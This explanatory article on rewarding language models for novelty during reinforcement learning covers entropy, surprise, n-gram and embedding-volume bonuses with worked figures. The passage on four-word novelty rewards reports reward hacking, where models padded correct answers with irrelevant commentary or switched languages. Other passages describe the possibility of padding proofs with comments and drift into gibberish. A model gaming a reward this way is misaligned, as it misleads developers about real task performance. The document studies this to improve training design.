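# Which Kinds of Novelty a Language Model Should Be Rewarded for Seeking

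## What does it mean to reward a language model for novelty?

A novelty reward is an extra score that a language model earns during training for producing something new. Developers add it to the ordinary score for doing a task well, mostly because training on the ordinary score alone tends to narrow a model's output to a few patterns. The idea is older than language models, and researchers have long given game-playing agents small bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations. Applying it to text is harder because a text can be new in its words, its subject, its argument or, if it is code, what it does when run. Training produces more of whichever kind of novelty it rewards.

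### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning trains the model by scoring its attempts, and treats it as a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy during training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the randomness in this process comes from the policy, since the environment only appends the chosen token to the text so far.

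Each rollout receives a *task reward* at the end, usually a single number for the whole output. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker supplies it, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For essays or advice, a *reward model* supplies it. This is a second model trained to score whole responses as people would. Training then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

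"High" needs a reference point. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of the two algorithms that dominate current practice, finds it by sampling a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scoring each against the group's average:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

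The usual measure of the result is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a policy solves a problem on 10% of independent tries, its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Extra tries help only if the answers vary, and models trained with reinforcement learning may vary theirs too little. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) note in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that when k is large, say 512, these models do worse than the models they started from.

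Work in this field also often uses *embeddings*, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent texts, with similar texts given nearby vectors. A common way to compute a response's embedding is to average the language model's own internal activations over all the response's tokens.

### Adding the bonus

In its simplest form the novelty reward is one more term in a sum:

total reward = task reward + weight × novelty bonus

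*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a weight of 0.1 on a bonus that grows with the distance between a rollout's embedding and those of the other rollouts. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, use a weight of 0.5 alongside a task reward of +1 or −1, and give the bonus only to correct answers.

Under GRPO, even these modest weights can let the bonus dominate the update. When every rollout in a group is correct, the task rewards are equal and cancel, so the only remaining differences come from the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales those differences to a standard deviation of one, whatever the weight was. (Variants of GRPO that skip the division keep the update small, but the bonus still sets its direction.) On problems a model has already mastered, it may therefore learn almost entirely from how novelty is defined. In Song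 and colleagues' design, the exploration bonus was similarly the dominant signal in all-correct groups, so they set it to zero for those groups.

### Novelty, diversity, surprise and entropy

Novelty is a property of a single output compared with other outputs, while diversity is a property of a set of outputs. A model that tells every user the same new joke scores high on novelty relative to human jokes and zero on diversity. One that rotates through ten old jokes scores high on diversity and zero on novelty. Names in the literature don't reliably follow this distinction. NoveltyBench (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures diversity by drawing ten answers to a prompt, grouping those that a user would gain nothing from seeing twice, and counting the groups. Since a novelty reward scores each rollout separately, it can only produce diversity as a by-product.

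Surprise is low predicted probability, usually written −log₂ p. It depends on a prediction, whereas the oldest form of novelty depends on a count of past occurrences. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses a separate bonus for each. The novelty bonus is the inverse square root of the number of times an observation has occurred, and the surprise bonus is the observation's negative log probability. If a display shows random digits, each digit has probability 1/10 and so carries 3.3 bits of surprise every time it appears, but the count-based bonus for the digit 7 has dropped to 0.1 by its hundredth appearance.

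Entropy is the average surprise of the policy's next token, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. It measures how random the policy is before it samples that token, but it doesn't measure which outputs are new. Many training recipes add an entropy term to keep the policy from becoming deterministic, but a policy can keep its entropy high by wording one idea in many ways.

### Diversity collapse

People usually add a novelty reward to counter *diversity collapse*, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few patterns during training. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, trace it to two features of the training set-up. The checker gives every correct answer the same reward, which does nothing to preserve the rarer ones, and the policy learns only from what it samples. A correct answer with a small early lead is therefore sampled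 and reinforced more often, which increases its lead. A rare one eventually stops appearing in rollouts and so can't recover.

The ModeBench benchmark consists of problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a checker that identifies which solution an answer reached. Its diversity score is the probability that two correct answers differ. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the score fell after reinforcement learning in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five kinds of problem. In the programming tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. Seven large commercial models also showed little diversity, averaging fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, eight per graph, but produced an average of only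 1.16 different colourings per graph.

In the most recent measurement, *REI* (November 2026), Zou, Feng and colleagues trained models to propose ideas for improving software systems and had a language model sort the proposals into families of methods, such as changing the loss function or the architecture. Under GRPO, policy entropy fell from 2.11 to 1.94 and statistics of wording changed by 2–8%, but statistics of method changed by 18–29%. On a second task, speeding up the training of a small language model, the most common family rose from 42% of proposals before GRPO to 62% after. A more accurate verifier made the concentration worse. Measuring only entropy or vocabulary would have missed most of this. *BODHI* (2026) reports the same pattern in reasoning tasks, where trained policies concentrated in meaning as well as in wording.

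Reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause of the narrowing. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares the answers of 105 models, cites evidence that models already converge after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which they imitate example answers. In creative writing, the narrowing is easy to see but hard to trace to a particular training stage. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 finished models and found the word "light" in more than 40% of each model's poems. The top 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems.

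A loss of diversity does not always matter. A second correct colouring of a graph may be of no use to anyone, and d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not measure a solution's worth. They also offer a remedy that uses no novelty bonus, which is to store one example of each correct solution and keep retraining the model on all of them equally. On ModeBench this raised both accuracy and diversity, whereas the other methods they tested, some of which reward rarity, gained mostly in single domains.

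### Two choices in every design

Anyone who does pay for novelty has to settle on a measure and on a comparison set.

The measure of novelty determines which differences between outputs count as novel. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, a 2026 paper, lists schemes that use answer counts, low probability, embeddings, hidden states and an outside model that compares meanings. Novelty measures compare outputs at roughly four levels: tokens, position in an embedding space, meaning or strategy, and behaviour (what the output does when executed).

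The comparison set is what an output must differ from to count as novel. It may be the other rollouts in the same batch or the model's own history, as in *PPO-HSC* (2026), which measures the distance to the nearest entry in a library of earlier valid solutions. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes a similar distinction for game-playing agents, between global bonuses, which compare a situation with everything an agent has ever encountered, and episodic bonuses, which compare it only with what the agent has encountered in the current episode.

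Training produces different results depending on whether an answer's novelty is judged against the model's past answers or against others in the same batch. Song and colleagues' historical bonus shrinks with repetition. It is at most the inverse square root of the number of times the model has given an answer, so the maximum for the fourth appearance is half that for the first. The batch bonus doesn't shrink this way, because an old answer receives it again whenever the other answers in the batch are different. They found that comparison with history helps pass@1 but doesn't guarantee varied answers from the finished model, while comparison within the batch helps pass@k.

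Novelty could also be measured against the original model's outputs or against human work. Designers mostly use the original model for the opposite purpose, to keep the policy close to it. *PPO-HSC* penalizes drift from the original model to stop the policy from earning novelty rewards with gibberish. Human work has so far been used mainly for evaluation. NoveltyBench, for example, has eight human answers for each of 100 prompts, all written by the paper's own authors.

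### One prompt, four answers

A constructed example, modelled on a ModeBench task, shows how much rides on the measure. The prompt asks for a function that takes a composite number n and returns any divisor other than 1 and n. The policy's usual answer, which serves as the comparison set, is a loop that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on and returns the first number that divides n. Now the policy produces four other answers, all correct:

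| Answer | Surprise per token (bits) | Embedding distance | Strategy | Returns for 12, 15, 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: loop upwards from 2 | 0.4 | 0 | trial division | 2, 3, 3 |
| A: the same loop, with variables named *marmalade* and *zeppelin* | **1.9** | 0.08 | trial division | 2, 3, 3 |
| B: the same loop, beneath the full text of a standard software licence | 0.2 | **0.45** | trial division | 2, 3, 3 |
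| C: build a list of primes with a sieve, return the first that divides n | 0.7 | 0.15 | **prime sieve** | 2, 3, 3 |
| D: the loop run downwards from n − 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | trial division | **6, 5, 7** |

The figures for surprise and distance are invented; the returned values are exact. A token measure favours A, whose variable names are improbable. An embedding measure favours B: the model knows the licence by heart, so its words are highly predictable, but they fill most of the text and drag the average vector towards legal prose. A judge of strategy favours C, and a test of behaviour favours D, which differs from the usual answer by a few characters and returns different numbers every time. (A stricter judge might count D as a new strategy too. Where one strategy ends and the next begins is itself a decision.)

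All four answers pass the checker, so only the novelty bonus determines the update. If the answer ranked most novel gets a bonus of 1 and the others get 0, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, whether the bonus is weighted at 0.5 or 0.001. Four designers who measured novelty differently would therefore train the same policy, on the same task, towards odd variable names, licence text, sieves or larger divisors. The bonuses also depend on the comparison set. If the policy had already written the sieve a thousand times, C would get no bonus for it.

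Real measures disagree in the same way. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents three correct solutions to one maths problem. Two use the same discriminant argument with different algebra, and the third uses another method in similar notation. Standard measures of wording and of embedding distance both rate the two discriminant solutions as the more diverse pair.

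### How existing methods divide up

In their June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues sort six methods by granularity, meaning whether the signal applies to single tokens or to a whole rollout (a "trajectory").

| Method | Granularity | What earns the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| CD-RLHF | token | prediction error, only on tokens outside the most likely few |
| CDE | token | improbable wording, plus disagreement among estimates of the expected reward |
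| i-MENTOR | trajectory | prediction error over the full reasoning, only on wrong answers |
| MERCI | trajectory | a low estimated count of similar reasoning |
| DACE | trajectory | certainty on easy problems, uncertainty on hard ones |
| INTUITOR | trajectory | the model's own certainty, with no task reward at all |

The last two reward confidence instead of novelty, and the survey suggests that confidence may be a more natural signal for a pretrained model. According to the survey, token-level methods take little compute, but a model can raise its score by writing incoherently. Trajectory-level signals seem more meaningful, though the survey leaves open whether they track meaningful novelty. Scoring whole rollouts also doesn't solve the harder problem of telling a new strategy from new phrasing, because the score can respond as easily to either.

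Yang and colleagues found no study that compares these methods on a shared benchmark. Each paper uses its own models, data and baselines, so the reported gains don't show which signal works best. Punjwani and Goldblum have since compared three bonuses on the same five maths benchmarks with one small model. They used each bonus to reward a separate "explorer" model, whose correct solutions then helped to train the final one. Mean accuracy was 48.9% with a bonus based on prediction error, 48.1% with one based on how little a response overlaps with the directions that earlier ones covered, and 47.4% with one based on distance to the nearest earlier responses, compared with 45.6% for ordinary training. But all three bonuses start from the model's internal activations, so the test compares only embedding-based methods, not those based on wording, meaning or behaviour.

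## What happens when improbable words are rewarded?

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the improbability of its own words is the easiest measure of novelty to compute. Rewards of this kind have improved results in contest maths and theorem proving, mostly where designers capped the reward or reserved it for correct answers. With weaker limits, such rewards have led models to pad their answers, switch languages and, at the extreme, write random text.

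### The entropy bonus

The entropy bonus is the oldest of these measures. It adds the policy's entropy, averaged over positions, to the quantity that training maximizes:

objective = usual objective + β × average of (−Σ p log p)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the bonus. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *CDE* that the bonus at a given position doesn't depend on which token the policy draws. If the policy gives a wrong step 90% of the probability and then takes it, it gets the same bonus as if it had drawn the right step.

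In language models, β is very hard to set. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, with two values of β. Nothing went wrong at 0.001, but at 0.005 the entropy exploded by step 40. In *Magistral* (2025), entropy fell on maths problems alone and rose excessively on a mixture of maths and programming, with the same coefficient on both datasets. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two.

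*TRE* (2026) attributes the problem to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the output. A game-playing agent chooses among a handful of moves, most of them legal, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. Flattening the distribution moves probability onto those wrong tokens. If the bonus puts 0.1% of the probability on nonsense at each step, the chance of at least one nonsense token is 3% over 32 tokens, 40% over 512 and more than 99% over 5,000. Consistent with this, the mildest bonus helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, when answers were limited to 32 tokens but not when the limit was 512.

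The pressure persists even as the text gets worse. According to *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026), the logarithm in the formula amplifies the push on the many tokens whose probability is close to zero. In its example, with β at 0.05, the policy ended up close to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which maximizes the entropy term but produces useless text.

One fix, from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), is to compute entropy over a reduced set of tokens and adjust β automatically during training. It isn't clear that the entropy bonus is needed at all, because Yang and colleagues found strong results in the literature both with and without one.

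### Rewarding a surprising answer

Dai and colleagues' own bonus scores the rollout that the policy actually produced. It is the average surprise of its tokens:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the text before it)

T is the number of tokens, and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). This is the logarithm of the rollout's *perplexity*, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Entropy is expected surprise, so the two bonuses are close relatives. The practical difference is that B belongs to a particular rollout, and a designer can therefore tie it to whether that rollout was right:

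total reward = r + ω × min(|r| ÷ κ, α × B)

Here r is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ω is a weight that changes over training. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1, which caps the bonus at a third of the task reward.

Two closing sentences for the same maths solution show what the cap does. The probabilities are invented, each word counts as one token, and ω is 1.

| Sentence | Probability of each word | B | Uncapped reward if right / wrong | Capped reward if right / wrong |
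|---|---|---|---|---|
| So the total is 12 | 0.60, 0.90, 0.70, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.21 | 1.21 / −0.79 | 1.21 / −0.79 |
| Thus our tally reads 12 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.97 | 2.77 | 3.77 / **1.77** | 1.33 / −0.67 |

The sentences mean the same thing, but the oddly worded one has thirteen times the surprise. With a cap, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Otherwise, an oddly worded wrong answer (1.77) would outscore a plainly worded right one (1.21).

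The cap also gives slightly unusual prose and gibberish the same bonus once both average at least 0.33 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 72%. This is mostly good, since it removes any incentive to write even stranger text. Length dilutes the bonus as well. In a 500-token solution, replacing the plain last line with the odd one raises the average by less than 0.03.

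Dai and colleagues prove that, with their bonus, more surprising correct answers gain more probability and more confident wrong answers lose more. They see the second effect as a useful penalty on confident mistakes. They found that under ordinary GRPO, correct answers start with lower perplexity than wrong ones, but the gap closes during training until the model's confidence no longer indicates whether it is right. Training with the bonus kept the gap open.

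But the cap only preserves the sign of the reward, and GRPO then subtracts the group's average, which can change that sign. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, seven in the plain wording above and one in the odd wording. The odd one has an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so training makes a wrong answer more likely because of its wording. Anyone using this bonus with GRPO should probably drop groups in which every answer is wrong.

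On four maths benchmarks, the bonus raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, another small open model, from 48.2 to 50.6. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, or about two problems. These gains depended on switching the bonus off abruptly partway through training. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full weight to the end, the average was 48.2, the same as without the bonus, and pass@16 on the AIME fell to 39.0%. Reducing the bonus gradually gave an average of 48.7 or 49.7, depending on the shape of the decline. Improbable wording seems to have helped the policy find solutions early in training and hindered it later.

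(*CDE*'s other bonus, for disagreement among estimates of the expected reward, doesn't depend on wording. With 16 estimates, it raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6 under PPO, the main alternative to GRPO.)

### Rewarding only some of the tokens

Most tokens in a sentence offer no real choice, and rewarding a departure from the obvious word there mainly damages the grammar. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore limit the bonus to tokens that are not among the policy's few most likely. Their method, CD-RLHF, is applied to open-ended tasks, where a reward model supplies the task reward.

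The bonus itself is a prediction error. A small network takes the language model's internal representation of the text so far, together with the chosen token, and predicts the representation that will follow. Then:

- if the token is among the policy's k most likely, the bonus is 0
- otherwise, the bonus is ½ × ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖

The network keeps learning, so a choice that the policy often makes becomes predictable and stops receiving much reward. Sun and colleagues use k = 1, which leaves about 20% of tokens eligible.

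On a summarization task, ordinary training roughly halved the variety of word sequences in Gemma-2B's output, from 0.40 to 0.21. CD-RLHF raised it to 0.28, recovering 37% of the loss, while the reward model's score rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95. CD-RLHF recovered only 18% of the lost variety in meaning, as measured by embeddings. The other three models trained on this task recovered 8–51% of the lost variety in wording and 6–11% in meaning, and each recovered more in wording. A reward for unlikely tokens also makes the meaning of the text more varied, but not by much.

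Sun and colleagues also extended the bonus to all tokens. Diversity stayed about the same as with the 20%, while the reward model's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.88, which supports the restriction. But the restriction only limits where the policy is rewarded for improbable words, and the bonus still doesn't depend on whether those words lead to anything useful.

### Favouring rare answers that are correct

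In theorem proving, a designer can check whether improbable words led to a correct proof. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. After ordinary GRPO training, the model proved more theorems than the original when allowed up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed several hundred. They found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs in a group of attempts, a tendency they call rank bias.

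Proofs that the model rarely finds are the ones that matter when it gets many attempts. If a model solves a theorem once in 512 tries on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it within 512 tries. Raising its success rate on each try by a fifth increases that chance to 70%. For a theorem that the model already solves half the time, the same improvement makes no visible difference over 512 tries.

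Their remedy ranks the proofs in a group by probability and takes a little away from the more probable ones:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) ÷ G)

G is the group size, here 32, and the most probable proof has rank 0. A correct proof earns 0.75 if it is the most probable in its group and 0.99 if it is the least probable. Wrong proofs earn nothing, however unusual. Because only the order counts, an extremely improbable proof has no advantage over one that is only slightly less likely than the rest. He et al. also skip every group in which all proofs pass or all fail, so differences in rank alone never cause an update.

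In principle, a model could still pad its proofs with comments. Lean ignores them, but each extra token lowers the probability of the whole proof, which the ranking uses.

The novelty reward helped the model solve more theorems, with a small loss at pass@1 and pass@2. Over a single pass through 9,600 theorems, the untrained model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with the novelty reward solved 8,023. But GRPO with two optimization steps per batch instead of one, and no novelty reward, solved 8,008. Both the novelty-reward and two-step variants also had a stronger penalty on drifting from the original model, which brought no substantial improvement alone. Combining the novelty reward with the extra step raised the total to 8,065. The reward's main advantage over the extra step is therefore that it saves time, since the second step adds about 70 seconds per batch.

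The trade-off was worse without a perfect checker. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same reward on chat with Llama-3.1-8B. The number of distinct answers out of ten rose from 2.08 to 3.53 and a creative-writing score rose from 659 to 724, but the win rate on a general chat benchmark fell from 48.7% to 45.6%.

Researchers disagree about which model's probabilities should determine what counts as unlikely. He et al. use the current policy, so a proof loses its bonus as it becomes common, and other proofs can then earn one. They saw the number of different proofs fall at first and then recover, and suggest that this may be a self-correcting mechanism. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) treats the changing reference as a defect because it drifts towards whatever the model already does well. Its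 bonus instead measures surprise under a frozen copy of the starting model, and only among correct answers to the same problem. With this bonus, the policy regained some of its ability to try an approach and abandon it, though direct calculation suffered somewhat.

That bonus averages only the most surprising tokens in each answer, so the effect of one odd sentence isn't diluted in a long solution. But a few strange words may then be enough to earn the reward.

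### Rewarding unshared word sequences

A designer can also ignore probabilities and compare the texts directly. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and one simple novelty score is the share of a rollout's n-grams that occur in no other rollout for the same prompt:

novelty = distinct n-grams found only in this rollout ÷ all n-grams in this rollout

Li and colleagues used this score, with n = 4, to test whether measuring meaning was worth the effort. Their main method, DARLING, multiplies each rollout's task reward by the share of other rollouts that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a trained classifier. They replaced that share with the four-word score and changed nothing else. The table gives their results, in per cent, for Qwen3-4B-Base on four sets of competition problems.

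| Novelty reward | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 | OlympiadBench pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 14.32 | 50.17 | 71.11 |
| None | 23.40 | 53.42 | 70.37 |
| Four-word sequences | 22.49 | 54.46 | 67.47 |
| Meaning | **26.91** | **61.04** | **74.41** |

Compared with no novelty reward, rewarding new word sequences slightly lowered pass@1 and slightly raised pass@128. Rewarding differences in meaning raised both scores, and by much larger margins.

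Even the one-point gain at pass@128 is shaky. It comes from two contests with 30 problems each, and the average gives them the same weight as OlympiadBench, which has 675. On OlympiadBench, the model scored lower after training with the four-word reward than before.

When Li and colleagues read the outputs, they often found text in a different language or remarks about how difficult the problem was. In their printed example, the model gives its final answer to a geometry problem, 8, and then adds headed sections on which part was fuzzy, what was learnt, what similar problems might look like, and how difficult the problem would be in a contest for younger pupils. None of this helps to solve the problem. It is a case of *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

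A model can increase its reward by adding unusual commentary to a solution. A correct solution with 300 four-word sequences, of which 120 occur in no other rollout, has a novelty of 0.40. Adding 200 sequences of commentary, all of them unique, raises the novelty to 320 ÷ 500, or 0.64, and increases the reward by 60% without changing the mathematics. Switching languages raises novelty even more, because a solution in French shares hardly any word sequences with seven in English.

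Multiplying the reward by correctness did not prevent this, because the checker evaluates only the final answer. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes the same behavior under a different diversity reward, where the model added irrelevant text after a correct answer. The paper reports that this stopped once a reward model scored the entire response.

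### Chat and creative writing

That probably explains why word-level novelty does better in conversation. A reward model scores the whole reply, so padding and stray French lower the reward. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison on chat prompts with Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns show percentage win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the last shows the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

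| Novelty reward | General chat | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.57 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Four-word sequences | 53.82 | **71.9** | 3.59 |
| Meaning | **55.15** | 68.8 | **5.49** |

The four-word reward roughly matched the semantic one in judged quality. The creative-writing scores have a margin of error of about three points either way. The four-word reward produced fewer distinct answers than the semantic one, but clearly more than using no novelty reward.

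All three rows come from training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues measure the two novelty rewards against a baseline that keeps the division and scores only 48.74 on general chat. Dropping the division accounts for about four of the five points of quality that the four-word reward appears to add in that comparison, and the reward itself adds mostly variety.

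A word-level bonus also takes far less computation than a semantic one. Counting shared word sequences takes ordinary string matching, and the perplexity bonus uses probabilities that the policy has to compute anyway. The semantic reward needed two classifiers, one for chat trained on human judgements and one for maths trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. With eight rollouts per prompt, it also has to compare up to 28 pairs for each prompt. For a chat model that already has a decent reward model, a word-level bonus is a reasonable first option to try.

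In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), part of the reward was for varied named entities, such as the names of people and places. The trained model used more than twice as many of them in its stories as the baseline did. A variant of the reward penalizes straying from the baseline's usual number, so that a story can't score well just by naming more people and places.

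## What happens when distance in an embedding space is rewarded?

An embedding turns a whole response into one vector, so a designer can reward responses for lying far apart instead of for using unusual words. Three geometric measures are common: the average distance between responses, the volume that their vectors span, and a bonus that shrinks as more earlier responses point in the same direction. A model can maximize average distance by producing two clusters of near-identical responses. The other two measures avoid that, and models trained on them often find a correct answer in fewer tries. But when all the responses solve the same problem, their embeddings mostly reflect how they are written, so responses that are farther apart do not necessarily use more methods.

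### Average distance

*Cosine similarity* is the dot product of two vectors after each has been scaled to length one. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Cosine distance is 1 minus this number, so it runs from 0 to 2. The simplest diversity score averages it over all pairs:

diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs

*SD-E²* (2026) applies this formula, limited to values between 0 and 1, to the different strategies that a model tries within a single response. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, turn the same similarities into an adjustment for each rollout:

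adjusted reward = reward ÷ (1 + sum of similarities to the other rollouts)

In a group of six, a correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 to each of the others keeps 18% of its reward, while one with a similarity of 0.5 keeps 29%. This adjustment raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five maths benchmarks from 54.8 to 56.7 under GRPO, and from 56.0 to 58.2 under a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The second gain is weak evidence because about 70% of it comes from three extra problems solved in two small contests.

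### The volume that the answers span

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* proposes a different measure, under the name DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization). It works in three steps:

1. Sample a few responses to the same prompt, usually four, and embed each as a vector of length one.
2. Put the dot product of every pair into a square table, the similarity matrix L.
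3. Compute the determinant of L, which equals the squared volume of the slanted box that has these vectors as its edges.

For two responses with similarity s, the determinant of their similarity matrix is 1 − s². It is 1 when their embeddings are at right angles, 0.19 when their similarity is 0.9, and 0 when they are duplicates. With more responses, a single pair of duplicates makes the determinant 0, however different the rest are.

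Four unit vectors are enough to show how this differs from average distance. The last two columns belong to DQO's practical version, explained below.

| Four answers | Average distance | Determinant of L | Determinant of L + I | DQO bonus per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Two opposite clusters of two | **1.33** | 0 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Two clusters of two at right angles | 0.67 | 0 | 9 | 0.41 |
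| Four answers at right angles | 1.00 | **1** | **16** | **0.69** |

Of the six pairs in the opposite clusters, two are duplicates at distance 0 and four are opposites at distance 2, so the average distance is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33. This is the highest average that any four vectors can reach. Four answers at right angles average only 1.00, so a policy trained on average distance would do better with two answers, each given twice, than with four unrelated ones.

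Real answers to one prompt rarely have opposite embeddings, but the reward still favours extremes. For unit vectors, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, and squared distances grow fastest when responses are at the far ends of the available range. An answer halfway between two extremes can lower the average distance even if it is the only one of its kind.

The determinant measures volume, and a vector and its opposite span none because they lie along the same line. Four answers split between two opposite clusters therefore score no better than four copies of one answer. If an embedding did place an argument and its rebuttal at opposite ends of a line, DQO would treat the rebuttal as a repeat.

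DQO adds the logarithm of the determinant to the task reward. For near-duplicates the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm approaches minus infinity, which destabilizes training. DQO therefore adds the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each response then earns the increase in the logarithm that its presence brings:

bonus = α × log(determinant of L + I with this response ÷ the same determinant without it)

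When the weight α is 1, a response in a group of four earns 0.22 if all four are identical and 0.69 if its embedding is at right angles to the others'.

The weight on the identity matrix largely determines how strongly the reward favors distinct answers. Cutting it to a tenth of its usual value widens the reward gap between a fourth copy and a fully distinct answer from 0.47 to 2.12. On Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, this change raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96. But it also lowered the reward model's score for the best of ten responses from 8.74 to 6.38, well below the 8.39 of ordinary training.

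At the usual weight, DQO beat ordinary training on Dolly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2% and barely changed pass@1. An entropy bonus, which works at the token level, did slightly better on GSM8K, at 92.6%, but lowered the best-of-ten score on Dolly to 7.70. The embedding-based reward was therefore better than the token-level bonus for open-ended writing, but not for short maths problems.

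### Recommending a city

The clearest comparison of the two measures is a toy task in the DQO paper where the prompt asks for a city to visit and a reason. The researchers trained a model with each reward, then sampled 100 recommendations from each model. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the effective number of cities. This is the number of equally common cities that would make two recommendations name the same city as often as the model's do.

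| Reward | Cities named | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only (GRPO) | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| With average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 2.6 |
| With the determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 3.4 |

The model trained on average distance recommended just two cities in 85 of its 100 recommendations, as expected from the argument about clusters. The model trained on the determinant recommended eleven cities, but seven of them appeared only once and the top three made up 86 of the 100 recommendations. Measured by the effective number of cities, most of the improvement came from adding any distance reward at all, and the determinant added a smaller gain.

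New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South, so geography probably doesn't explain why they were far apart in the embedding space. The encoder's input combined each city's name with the reason for visiting. A traveller who wanted a range of trip types might have grouped the recommendations quite differently.

### A bonus that shrinks with repetition

The elliptical bonus scores one response against those that came before it. If h is the new response's vector, then:

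bonus = h′ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of g g′ over all earlier vectors g

The matrix Σ records how much earlier responses have covered each direction, and its inverse divides by that coverage. The regularization constant λ keeps the inverse finite in directions that no earlier response has covered.

Suppose λ is 1 and the model has already given the same answer n times, with unit vector u. Σ then equals 1 + n along u and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The answer's next occurrence earns a bonus of 1 ÷ (1 + n), so the first earns 1, the second a half and the tenth a tenth. After nine copies, a perpendicular response still earns 1, and a response with a similarity of 0.8 to the repeated answer earns 0.64 ÷ 10 + 0.36, or about 0.42. The bonus therefore works much like one based on a count of past occurrences, but it can be used for texts that never recur exactly. This makes it similar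 to the pseudo-counts used with game-playing agents.

The elliptical bonus also expresses nearly the same preference as DQO's volume bonus. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* that adding a response to a set raises the log-determinant by log(1 + elliptical bonus). For example, a fourth copy of a response has an elliptical bonus of 1/4, so it raises the log-determinant by log(1.25), which is the 0.22 in the table above.

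GCPO computes the volume over correct answers only and keeps the group's total reward fixed, so novelty only shifts reward among correct answers. For example, if two of three correct answers are identical, the third has an embedding at right angles to theirs, and the volume term has a weight of 1, the duplicates receive 0.92 each and the distinct answer receives 1.16. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.3 with GCPO and 32.9 with DQO.

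### Choosing among samples

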